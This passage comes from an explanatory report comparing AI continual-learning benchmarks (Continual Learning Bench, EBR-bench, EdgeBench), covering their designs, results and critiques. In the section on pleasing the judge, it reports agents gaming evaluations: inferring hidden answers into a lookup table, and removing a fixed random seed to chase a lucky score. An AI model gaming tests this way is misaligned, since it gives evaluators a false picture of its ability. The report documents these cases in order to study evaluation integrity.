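| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates of products and stores | 71% |
| Database | 40 | Layout and quirks of the data | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones now silent | 24% |
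| Codebase | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patients' characteristics affect survival | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three opponents | 3% |

Almost half of the 25.4% average comes from the 12 sales forecasts. Without them it would be about 16%.

In the disease studies, the agent never sees its score and can only check whether the studies are consistent with each other. This check seems to be a weak form of the feedback the admission conditions require. The experts who reviewed the task judged it learnable, but no system made much progress.

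In poker, the agent does see how each hand turns out, but Sonnet's gain of 23 big blinds had a standard error of 20, so it may not have learned anything. With the notepad, Sonnet won 202 fewer big blinds than with no experience.

The best way to keep experience also varied between tasks, so no single ranking of memory systems would fit them all. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 36% on the database task, compared with 24% for full history, but on radio monitoring Mem0 scored 20% and full history 38%.

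### Stability and plasticity

Every task has stages, like the periods before and after the database migration. Asawa and colleagues use them to split normalized gain into stability, the benefit of old knowledge in a new stage, and plasticity, the benefit of adapting within a stage. Gain on the first problem of each stage counts as stability, because the system has had no feedback from that stage yet, and gain on later problems counts as plasticity. They weight each part by its share of the problems and divide by the task's headroom, so the two parts add up to the normalized gain.

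The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability. Full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and full history, both with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, which suggests that they learned within each stage but carried little over to the next.

These figures are weak evidence about retention. In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and a system has no earlier experience to draw on for question 1. Across all six tasks, 20 of the 301 problems come first in a stage, and only 14 of those follow an earlier stage.

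The weighting also makes stability look small. Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on every database question without experience, and 0.5 on every question after the first when it keeps its experience. The migration has not hurt it, but its stability would be about 1% and its plasticity about 36%.

The split also doesn't measure forgetting in the usual sense, because that would require returning to earlier work. Only the poker task brings back an earlier stage, when two of the opponents return.

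### Holding on to wrong beliefs

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. For example, an agent that relies only on what it learned before the database migration will keep getting answers wrong afterward.

Agents also failed to use good evidence they already had. By the 15th dataset in the disease task, one agent had seen earlier studies that recorded family history, protein levels and cognitive tests, none of which were in the new dataset. Its notepad contained relevant information from those studies, but the agent decided that the 28 patient groups it couldn't observe came from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival estimates. It scored 0.005, almost the same as using the study's average for everyone.

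An agent can also revise its conclusions too easily. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945, concluded that its forecast for king-size bed frames in New York was too high, and changed it to about 228 a year. When its next score was 0.936, it concluded that the new forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580. The score covered 75 forecasts at once, and *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out that it need not show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

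Asawa's intuition is that elaborate memory systems can make it harder to correct a belief, because a model may be too confident in what it has already written down. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) measured how often stored lessons do harm. They took the memories that four systems had built on three of the tasks and repeated later problems with and without each entry. Depending on the system and the task, 12% to 33% of the entries lowered later scores. Their criterion would mislabel about 2.5% of harmless entries as harmful by chance. Some of the harmful entries were out of date, and others didn't fit the later problems or relied on information that was no longer available.

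### Limits and later results

The benchmark has only six tasks, with 12 to 120 problems each. Asawa acknowledges that these series may be too short to show the limits of full history. The June study didn't include any system that changes its weights. The benchmark also has no human baseline yet, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some tasks.

In late November 2026, the official leaderboard still had no models newer than those in the June paper. Other researchers have used the tasks with newer models, mostly to test their own methods.

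Huang and Ma built a memory system called RIKA, which accepts a lesson immediately if feedback directly confirms it. It accepts broader conclusions only after enough later experience supports them. Across four models, RIKA's normalized gain was 20% to 24%, compared with 15% to 18% for full history, so a well-designed memory can do better than full history. Full history still had a larger gain than Mem0 with all four models and a larger gain than ACE with three.

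Huang and Ma's results are only a partly independent check of the June results. Their full-history scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash match the June scores to within 0.001 on five of the six tasks, so both sets probably come from the same runs. The new evidence on full history comes from the other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also beat full history. It keeps a collection of separate prompts and checks each revision against earlier examples. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it averaged 36.3 across the six tasks, compared with 22.2 for full history. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the scores were 18.0 and −3.5, which suggests that a small model may benefit little from a long raw record.

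The most serious challenge to full history comes from Meta. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, shuffled the six tasks together with 97 customer-service conversations from a banking test, keeping each task's own problems in order. They compared one shared history with separate histories, where the model reads each new problem and decides which history it belongs to. In a third version, the model could also choose among five kinds of memory. The normalized gains were as follows:

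| Model | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate, with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.9% | 19.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Keeping the full history worked well in June, when each task came in its own uninterrupted series, but a real office assistant would rarely get its work that way. Sorting the problems into separate histories restored most of the benefit. But some of that improvement may come from extra space, because each separate history could hold 100,000 tokens, while the shared history had to fit everything within the same limit.

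These scores aren't directly comparable with the June ones, partly because Philip and colleagues corrected a flaw in the codebase task. In the released version, an agent could find later fixes in the project's records and see the tests that would grade its work. The published totals don't show whether any agent took advantage of this.

They also stopped agents from keeping files between sales forecasts. The benchmark's designers had deliberately allowed saved files so that agents could reuse their code and forecasting models. But these files give every system a second memory besides the one being tested, which makes it hard to tell whether the large gains on that task came from full history or any other method.

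None of these later studies ran the benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, or any system that changes its weights as it works through the problems.

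## Ten attempts at an obscure board game (EBR-bench)

EBR-bench tests whether an AI system gets better at a board game by playing it ten times in a row. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and only the last two count. The research group Epoch AI built the test and published the first results in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). EBR-bench repeats one long task, which takes an experienced person two to four hours each time, whereas Continual Learning Bench uses many short problems with a shared structure.

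### Why Earthborne Rangers

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with hostile creatures and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could plausibly get better at. The game is obscure, so models probably haven't memorised how to win it. Nearly everything happens on text cards, so trouble interpreting images can't explain a poor score. The player has to plan both which cards to put in a deck and how to use them each turn. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

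Epoch AI treats learning a game as a stand-in for learning a job because both involve working something out from scratch. It adds that a model that can do this might pick up dangerous skills after its release.

Earthborne Rangers is obscure, but anyone can buy it, whereas ARC Prize keeps most of its games private. Epoch AI thinks focused training could plausibly raise a model's score on Earthborne Rangers or on similar games. As with ARC-AGI-3, a rising score may partly reflect such training.

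### How a run works

Each playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that can last 25. The player can complete up to 21 objectives, which include missions, rewards and certain notable events. The headline score is the higher score from the last two playthroughs, according to Epoch AI's documentation page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Testers repeat the ten-playthrough run five times for each model, or ten times for older models.

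The agent learns from its instructions that only the last two playthroughs count and that it can use the others to explore. The instructions include a shortened rulebook and the best expert score at the time, 20 out of 21, but not the objectives, which the agent has to discover. It can look up cards, view the map, read the full rules, and keep notes in a folder.

The agent needs its notes because the history of a run doesn't fit in the context window. The harness compacts that history several times in each playthrough, and the agent can rely only on its notes to preserve specific facts. An agent that never wrote down which deck worked best in the third playthrough may have no record of it by the ninth.

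### Flat scores in July 2026

At launch, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play up to 30 times and counted the last six playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the expert's 20. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher, which means that starting skill had improved over the year but learning ability had not.

The evidence was thin at that point because each model had completed only one to three runs and the expert baseline came from one experienced player's recollections. Instructions revised in August also stated more clearly that the agent was responsible for finding the objectives, so some early agents may not have fully understood what they were supposed to learn.

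The clearest weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Careless play therefore costs the player time as well as cards:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

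These figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

The deck has 24 cards, and a player presumably draws one each round. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds and the two models about 39, so the models would have to complete about twice as many objectives per round to match the expert. The models tended to pursue objectives without first dealing with whatever was causing the fatigue.

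Low fatigue doesn't always mean good play. Gemini 3.1 Pro had very little fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24 because it was ending each day as quickly as possible to reach the scored playthroughs, and so it wasted four chances to learn.

The agents also explored too few decks. Epoch AI estimates that the best possible score with the strongest deck may be twice that with the weakest. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. A careful learner could try most of them in the 24 practice playthroughs, but each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its playthroughs. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1, both older models, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Better notes alone wouldn't fix this, because an agent can't record how well a deck works without playing it.

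To test whether the models could use good advice even if they couldn't discover it themselves, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide that drew on an experienced player's knowledge. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI called modest for what was almost an answer key. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, and it had a larger effect, so the small gain in July was partly due to the first guide.

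### A separate score for learning

In late July, Epoch AI added a direct measure of improvement:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a ten-playthrough run − best of two in a separate two-playthrough run

In the short run, the agent knows that both playthroughs count and that it must do well immediately. If it completes 8 objectives in the short run and 11 at the end of a long run, its learning score is 3. Each figure is the better of two attempts, so neither benefits from extra chances to get lucky.

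Comparing the first two playthroughs of the long run with the last two would be simpler but could mislead, because the agent can act on the fact that the early ones don't count. A model that wasted the early playthroughs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted four of its later ones, would seem to have improved enormously when it began to play seriously.

The short run resembles the stateless run in Continual Learning Bench, except that the agent can still use what it learned in the first playthrough during the second. The learning score therefore measures how much the agent gains from eight more playthroughs. A model would score close to zero if it mastered the game after one playthrough or started with little room to improve.

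Models' first learning scores were about zero or below, which Epoch AI attributes to poor note-taking. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, almost a quarter of the scale, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. These gains are differences between averages of perhaps five runs each, so the gap between 2 and 3 may be chance. A gain of 5 is less likely to be chance, although Epoch AI does not say which setting produced it.

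### The human study

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch AI had people play under conditions as close to the agents' as it could make them. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators and excluded two who dropped out early. Some participants already knew the game. Participants played through a text interface on the same game engine, with the same information as the agents.

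Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for a final score of at least 10, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", or a 50% bonus for at least 15. The bonuses gave them a reason to care about their score, whereas ARC-AGI-3's human testers had no such reason to save actions. Participants could stop before the tenth playthrough only by declaring in advance that their next two would count, so they couldn't quit right after a lucky game.

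The best human score so far is a perfect 21. The average is harder to interpret because the 13 players were acquaintances of the researchers rather than a sample of the public, and because the average depends on how many of them had played before.

Epoch AI calculates a person's learning score by subtracting their best result in the first two playthroughs from their best result in the final two. The score can't come from a separate short run, as it could with a fresh copy of a model, because a person can't forget earlier playthroughs and start again.

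People may look like better learners than they are, because they knew their early playthroughs didn't count. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that participants made an earnest effort from the start. But an earnest player might still lose points by trying a risky deck to see what it does. A second group of people who played only twice, with both attempts counting, would give a fairer comparison.

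### The overpowered card

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. According to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the test's developers, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card.

The card lets a player skip much of the game, including the need to limit fatigue and travel efficiently. It is legal to use, and the best human player in the study also used it. Earlier models had played the card too, but none had worked out how to use it fully. Epoch AI removed it from the game and from all the reference material because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

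Whether finding the trick counts as learning depends on how Astra found it. If the model worked out the card's value by reading it before the first playthrough, it was using a skill it already had, and it would do just as well in a two-playthrough run. If it noticed the card's effect during play, wrote it down and built later decks around it, that was the kind of learning EBR-bench is meant to measure. Finding a legitimate way to work much faster would also be valuable in a real job.

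The ban still makes sense for measurement. When one discovery is enough for a perfect score, the test can't distinguish a model that has made only that discovery from one that has also learned to manage fatigue and choose good routes. It also can't measure further improvement once a model has a perfect score.

But changing the rules after seeing a model's results is risky, because testers could remove every strategy that works too well. Epoch AI calls the retroactive change unfortunate. It checked several other leading models and found that the ban did not significantly change their scores. It also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed, as a side experiment.

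The ban also affects the comparison with people, because the human study ended before it took effect. The person with the top human score on the chart could use the card, but new models can't.

### The outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of the test in July 2026. The auditors praised the game as "extremely well constructed" and found a bug in its software, which Epoch AI fixed in late August. They were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. They thought it under-elicits, meaning its set-up prevents models from showing what they can do.

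The auditors pointed out that agents could carry lessons forward only through notes and compaction summaries, and suggested turning each off to measure its contribution. Epoch AI replied that a model compacts several times in one playthrough, so a run without either would be impractical. It offered the two-playthrough run as a substitute because that run involves far less note-taking and compaction. The substitute shows whether more experience helps, but not whether the notes or the summaries were responsible.

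The auditors also found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. They recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes without being told to is part of the ability it wants to measure. It gave much the same answer to a proposal to warn agents before each compaction and schedule compactions at natural breaks in the game. Its reasoning makes sense if the goal is to predict how a model will behave when a user gives it a long job without further instructions. But poor notes are less convincing as evidence that a model cannot learn, since a few lines of instruction might fix the problem.

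Another suggestion was to give agents many more playthroughs. Epoch AI began trying runs of 18 playthroughs in late July, but dropped them on 22 September because they cost much more and made little difference. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models that have since shown substantial improvement, had not yet been released. Extra practice does little for a model that doesn't learn from the practice it already has, so the result may not hold for newer models.

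Finally, the auditors wanted every model to use the same compaction method. Epoch AI found this compelling but still lets models use their developers' own methods, because customers would normally have them. ARC Prize faced the same choice and publishes scores with both kinds of method.

Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably does not measure the upper limit of what models can learn. By launch, it had tried letting agents run code and replacing its simple harness with Claude Code and Codex, but neither change improved results significantly. In September it added an optional harness in which a lead agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game, hoping this would stop models from repeating the same strategy.

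### How much compaction changes the score

In August, Epoch AI reported results for five models at two compaction settings. The lower setting compacts the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, and the higher one does so when it fills about 90% of the context window, usually 880,000 to 950,000 tokens. The last column converts the differences into objectives.

| Model | Better setting | Difference (percentage points) | Difference (objectives) |
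|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Lower | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Higher | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lower | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lower | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Changing this one setting changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by as much as the learning scores of 2 to 3 that most frontier models had reached by October. The two models did better with opposite settings, so any single threshold would have put one at a disadvantage. More room for history did not generally help. GPT-5.5 may have done better with a short summary than with a long record in which it could overlook important details.

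Compaction can also distort the learning score. A ten-playthrough run has about five times as many compactions as a two-playthrough run, so a compaction method that loses useful information should hurt the longer run more. The model would then appear to learn less than it could with a better method.

For a while, Epoch AI tested every model at both settings and published the better result. Since 22 September it has used 250,000 tokens for all models except Anthropic's Fable series, the only models it found to benefit significantly from more.

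### The leaderboard in December 2026

The public leaderboard ranks models by their headline score, not by how much they improve. Epoch AI stopped publishing its learning charts in September because they were hard to keep up to date, and now analyses the data behind them internally.

The leaderboard also combines results from different versions of the test. The oldest scores are averages over the final playthroughs, while later ones take the better of two. Some models were tested with two compaction settings and received the better result, while others were tested with only one. Epoch AI replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with results from the game without the banned card, but did not update those of other older models. Small score differences between old and new models therefore mean little.

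The overall rise is too large for these changes to explain easily. In July, leading models were far below the expert. According to Epoch AI, since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored above the median human and have occasionally matched the best human.

The newest paper, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Calling them the first is hard to reconcile with the 5 objectives that Opus 5.5 had already gained by October. One possible explanation is that Opus 5.5 gained them only in a non-standard setting, such as the one with several agents.

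People's early experiments may have inflated their learning score, in which case the best models may already be closer to human players than Ou's "almost" suggests. But some participants had played before the study and had less left to learn, which would make the human score too low.

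## Learning curves over twelve-hour tasks (EdgeBench)

EdgeBench is a collection of 134 long tasks, such as analysing scientific data, rewriting software and completing mathematical proofs. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and submits repeated attempts, while testers record its best score so far. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released the benchmark in July 2026. Its two main findings were that agents' average scores follow a simple curve over time and that the speed at which agents learn doubles about every three months.

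Unlike EBR-bench, which measures improvement from one playthrough to the next, EdgeBench measures improvement only within a single task. It therefore can't show whether an agent would use its lessons on a later task or forget older ones.

### Tasks and feedback

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, divide the tasks into six groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data |
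| Software | 36 | Rewrite the program git in another language |
| Optimization | 19 | Plan delivery routes with time windows |
| Professional work | 19 | Write five parallel English exams with answer keys |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Complete a computer-checked proof about turning a sphere inside out |
| Games | 8 | Write a program that plays NetHack |

*EdgeBench* (2026), a summary from ByteDance's research division, Seed, reports that experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task, and a maximum of 320, on the tasks where their time was recorded. It also reports that the developers built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch. But some tasks involve famous material, such as the game NetHack. Players have been publishing advice on it for decades, so a model may know a lot about the game before it starts.

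The agent has a workspace with the task's files and some local tests, and it can run the tests as often as it likes. To get an official result, it must submit its work to a judge in a separate environment, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, a list of failures or other comments. Some tasks impose a waiting time between submissions. The harness also scores the agent's work at regular intervals without notifying the agent, and it keeps the agent going if it tries to stop early.

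Progress on a single task is usually uneven. On the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump, about seven points, came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent saw from the judge's feedback that its model of the two orbiting objects was the weakest part and concentrated on it.

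### The fitted curve

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on every task and averaged the scores at each moment. They then fitted this formula, which they call a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the average best score after t hours. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and tmid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score rises around tmid. Suppose Smax is 50 and tmid is 2 hours:

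| Hours worked | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| 12 | 42.9 | 35.5 |
| 24 | 46.2 | 38.8 |

When β is 1, the ratio of points gained to points still available grows in proportion to time. It is 1 to 1 at 2 hours, 3 to 1 at 6 hours and 6 to 1 at 12 hours. When β is 0.5, the ratio grows with the square root of time, so the agent gains more in the first hour but approaches the ceiling much more slowly.

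These are the measured scores and fitted values for the five models:

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Smax | tmid (hours) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

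GLM-5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling even though it came fourth. If we extend the fitted curves, it overtakes Opus 4.8 only after roughly two weeks of continuous work, so its ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the data. We also can't use tmid alone to compare how fast models learn, because it is the time each model takes to get halfway to its own ceiling. DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches its halfway point as quickly as GPT-5.5, but that point is a score of 17 for DeepSeek and 30 for GPT-5.5.

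People may follow a different learning curve. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Mang and colleagues on a long coding contest, in which AI agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving.

### Why the curve might have this shape

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation. They treat a task's score as the sum of many small achievements, such as a passed test or a proved lemma, and assume that each achievement makes others easier. For example, once a program runs, the agent can debug it. ByteDance's project page, Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), illustrates this with a network in which progress spreads from the points the agent has already unlocked.

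Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, so 1 − x is the share still locked. If unlocked achievements help about equally with all the locked ones, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). This product is 0.09 when x is 0.1, 0.25 when x is 0.5, and 0.09 again when x is 0.9. Progress is fastest midway because the agent has little to build on early and little left to gain near the end.

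This pace is per step of difficulty, not per hour. The researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search. If every level contains ten times as many possibilities as the one below, an agent that searches at a steady rate needs ten times as long for each new level. The difficulty it has reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time:

dx ÷ d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

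Solving this equation for x and multiplying by Smax gives the fitted formula.

The S shape appears only on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same width. On a linear axis, a curve with β below 1 rises fastest at the start and then slows down. All five fitted values of β are below 1, so the average agent does not start slowly.

The derivation requires that no single bottleneck holds up the rest of a task, that individual achievements are small, and that the ceiling stays fixed. For the average across tasks to follow the same curve, the tasks must also reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at similar speeds. The published scores for individual tasks do not fit this last requirement well. Between hours 2 and 12, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 49.3 to 52.0 on writing a compiler and from 7.5 to 48.4 on locating a source of groundwater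 contamination.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging such different tasks could produce a smooth S-shaped curve that their theory does not describe. They present the derivation as one mechanism sufficient to produce the log-sigmoid, not as proof that learning must work this way.

### What an R² of 0.998 proves

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match. The average for the five models was 0.998, but much of this close fit comes from how the researchers constructed the data.

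A best-so-far score can't fall, so if an agent ruins its program in the seventh hour, its curve stays flat. Each model's average combines 402 curves, which turns sudden jumps at different times into a smooth rise. Almost any formula with three adjustable parameters that rises and then flattens should fit such an average closely. Zhu and colleagues tried three other S-shaped formulas, and the typical errors ranged from 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. They accept that the data can't be used to choose between such similar curves, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of its proposed mechanism. A formula that never levels off fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717.

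The curve can arise without any learning. An agent that guesses at random and remembers nothing has the same chance of solving a given task in every hour, but some tasks are easier to guess than others. If the hourly success rates across tasks follow an exponential distribution (many low rates and a few high ones) with an average of 1 ÷ tmid, the share of tasks solved by time t is exactly t ÷ (t + tmid), which is the log-sigmoid with β equal to 1. With a maximum score of 50 and a tmid of 2 hours, the guesser would score 25, 37.5 and 42.9 after 2, 6 and 12 hours, the same as the learner in the worked example.

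The formula's forecasts are better evidence that it is useful. Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest, with a typical error of less than one point for every model. A forecast of no change after hour 6 would have been wrong by 2.0 to 4.5 points at hour 12. The formula also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, though with fewer models. It can therefore help someone decide whether longer runs are worthwhile across a large and varied set of tasks, but it is much less reliable for a single task.

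### One long run or six fresh starts

To test whether agents were learning or just getting more chances to be lucky, Zhu and colleagues had Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, working continuously and keeping its files, feedback and history. They then compared this with six separate two-hour attempts at each task, with everything erased between attempts and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts.

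Both methods allow the same total time and keep the best result, so a lucky attempt counts in either case, but only the continuous run can build on earlier work. The random guesser described above would do equally well under both methods because it doesn't use its history. The gap of 6.9 points is therefore much stronger evidence of learning than the shape of the curve. Continual Learning Bench makes the same kind of comparison between stateful and stateless runs.

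But the continuous run keeps unfinished work as well as what the agent has learned. If a program takes five hours to write, no two-hour attempt can finish it, however much the agent understands. The agent also spends time in each fresh attempt reading the instructions and setting up again. A fairer test of learning would erase the program but keep the agent's notes about it.

In another experiment, close to the opposite test, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 14 tasks, starting a new session at least every two hours but keeping all the files, including one for progress notes. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4, compared with 42.6 in a single continuing session, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6, compared with 26.1. Losing the conversation did no obvious harm when the files were kept, so most of the useful experience may have been in the files. Some of the GPT-5.4 results come from fewer than three valid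 runs.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found a similar benefit from continuing on two other benchmarks of long research and software tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. Using recorded runs, they calculated that replacing a running attempt with a fresh one after 10% of the allotted time would lower the final score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE.

Agents quit in 66% of AutoLab runs, and giving them a fresh start after they quit added 4.4 points. Quitting early makes learning curves hard to read, because a curve can flatten either when agents stop improving or when they stop working. GPT-5.5 ranked last of seven models for improvement over the whole time allowed, but second for improvement per hour worked. EdgeBench largely avoids this problem because its harness keeps agents working.

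### A longer context window

Zhu and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. It scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. The agent could save notes and other files with either window, but these did not fully make up for the shorter one.

The longer context window seems to have helped mainly in the first two hours, and the gap between the longer and shorter windows narrowed slightly as the run went on. The researchers conclude that longer context improves retention, but we would expect the gap to widen if the shorter window made the agent forget more and more. The longer window also does not help with every kind of task, since the same model did slightly better on EBR-bench with a shorter history.

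Context window length also affects the EdgeBench ranking. Opus 4.8 had the 1-million-token window in the main comparison, while the other four models had compaction set at 200,000 or 256,000 tokens. Its final lead over GPT-5.5 was 2.9 points, smaller than the gain from the longer window on the 42 tasks.

### Learning to please the judge

Feedback that helps an agent learn a task can also help it cheat. While developing the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues gave one agent a fluid-dynamics problem and told it the size of its error on each case. The agent made more than 400 submissions, used the errors to work out the hidden answers, and stored them in a table. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The agent's table is a real example of Chollet's lookup table, and its score would look like outstanding progress on a learning curve.

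In NetHack, another agent removed a fixed random seed after recognizing that more variable results would improve its chance of getting one very high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, limited some feedback and tested agents on hidden random seeds. They acknowledge that these measures can't prevent every such strategy.

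### Does learning speed double every three months?

A model that starts with more knowledge may improve faster without being a better learner. To reduce this effect, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 6.9. They tested models released between September 2025 and May 2026 and defined learning speed as points gained in two hours. Learning speed doubled about every three months, based on a trend line through the two best models at each release date.

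EdgeBench also reports that learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. That is about three doublings, or one every 74 days. Doubling every 91 days would have produced only a 5.4-fold rise over the same period.

Both figures can be right, because the eightfold rise compares two models, while the trend line uses all the leading ones and doesn't have to pass through either of those two. If GPT-5-Codex were 18% below the line and GPT-5.5 were 22% above it, a 5.4-fold rise along the line would become an eightfold rise between the models. The trend is the better summary, since a comparison of two models depends heavily on whether either was unusual. For example, if the older model gained 3 points and the newer one 24, the rise would be eightfold, but one more point for the older model would make it sixfold.

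The choice matters for forecasts because doubling every three months means a 16-fold rise in a year, while doubling every 74 days means about a 31-fold rise. Neither rate can last long on this measure, since a model that starts at 7 on a 100-point scale can gain at most 93 points.

Agents with similar first scores may also differ in what they already know. Each agent decides when to submit, and a capable one may submit a crude version first to see how the judge responds. Its low first score would then understate the skill it already had, and the points it gained soon afterwards would count as learning.

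### Learning or faster work

An agent that makes more attempts per hour can gain more per hour without learning more from each one. Zhu and colleagues found, however, that newer models did not consistently submit more often, but that a larger share of their submissions set a new best score. This counts against explaining the trend by more attempts alone. But a better programmer would also produce more successful submissions, even without learning more from feedback. The time horizons of the evaluation group METR, which rate models by the length of task they can complete, also rise when models become more skilled. Repeating the restart experiment with each generation of models would help to separate greater skill from better learning, since the fresh attempts would show how much a model can do without accumulated experience. The published experiment covers only Opus 4.8.

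Elapsed time also includes delays that have nothing to do with the model. GPT-5.4 suffered more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Zhu and colleagues argue that such delays belong in the measurement because real users experience them too. Including them makes sense for predicting how much work gets done in a day, but not for comparing how well models learn.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead used a standardized clock, which assumes fixed speeds for reading and writing text and adds the measured time for running tools. They tested their own model, Avalon-M1-Mini, on 49 of ByteDance's 51 public tasks, leaving out tasks that agents could cheat on or that had technical problems. They ran the model alone and in teams where a lead agent could hire up to two, four or eight others, for 784 runs in total.

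The log-sigmoid could again describe the curve of average scores. This supports using the formula to summarize another model's scores, but it does not test the theory behind the formula. A single agent finished at 18.5, a team of up to four at 19.8, and a team of up to eight at 18.1. All three setups used the same model weights, so the small differences in gain per hour came from how the agents organized their work or from chance.

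The harness affects scores here too. In 12-hour runs on EdgeBench's games, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let a second agent revise the harness after every three submissions or every two hours, whichever came first. This raised the best scores by an average of 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, compared with ordinary continued work.

ByteDance's published scores stop at models released in May 2026, so they can't tell us whether the three-month doubling has continued since then.

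## Simulated new jobs (Trainee-Bench and the Continual Learning Exam)

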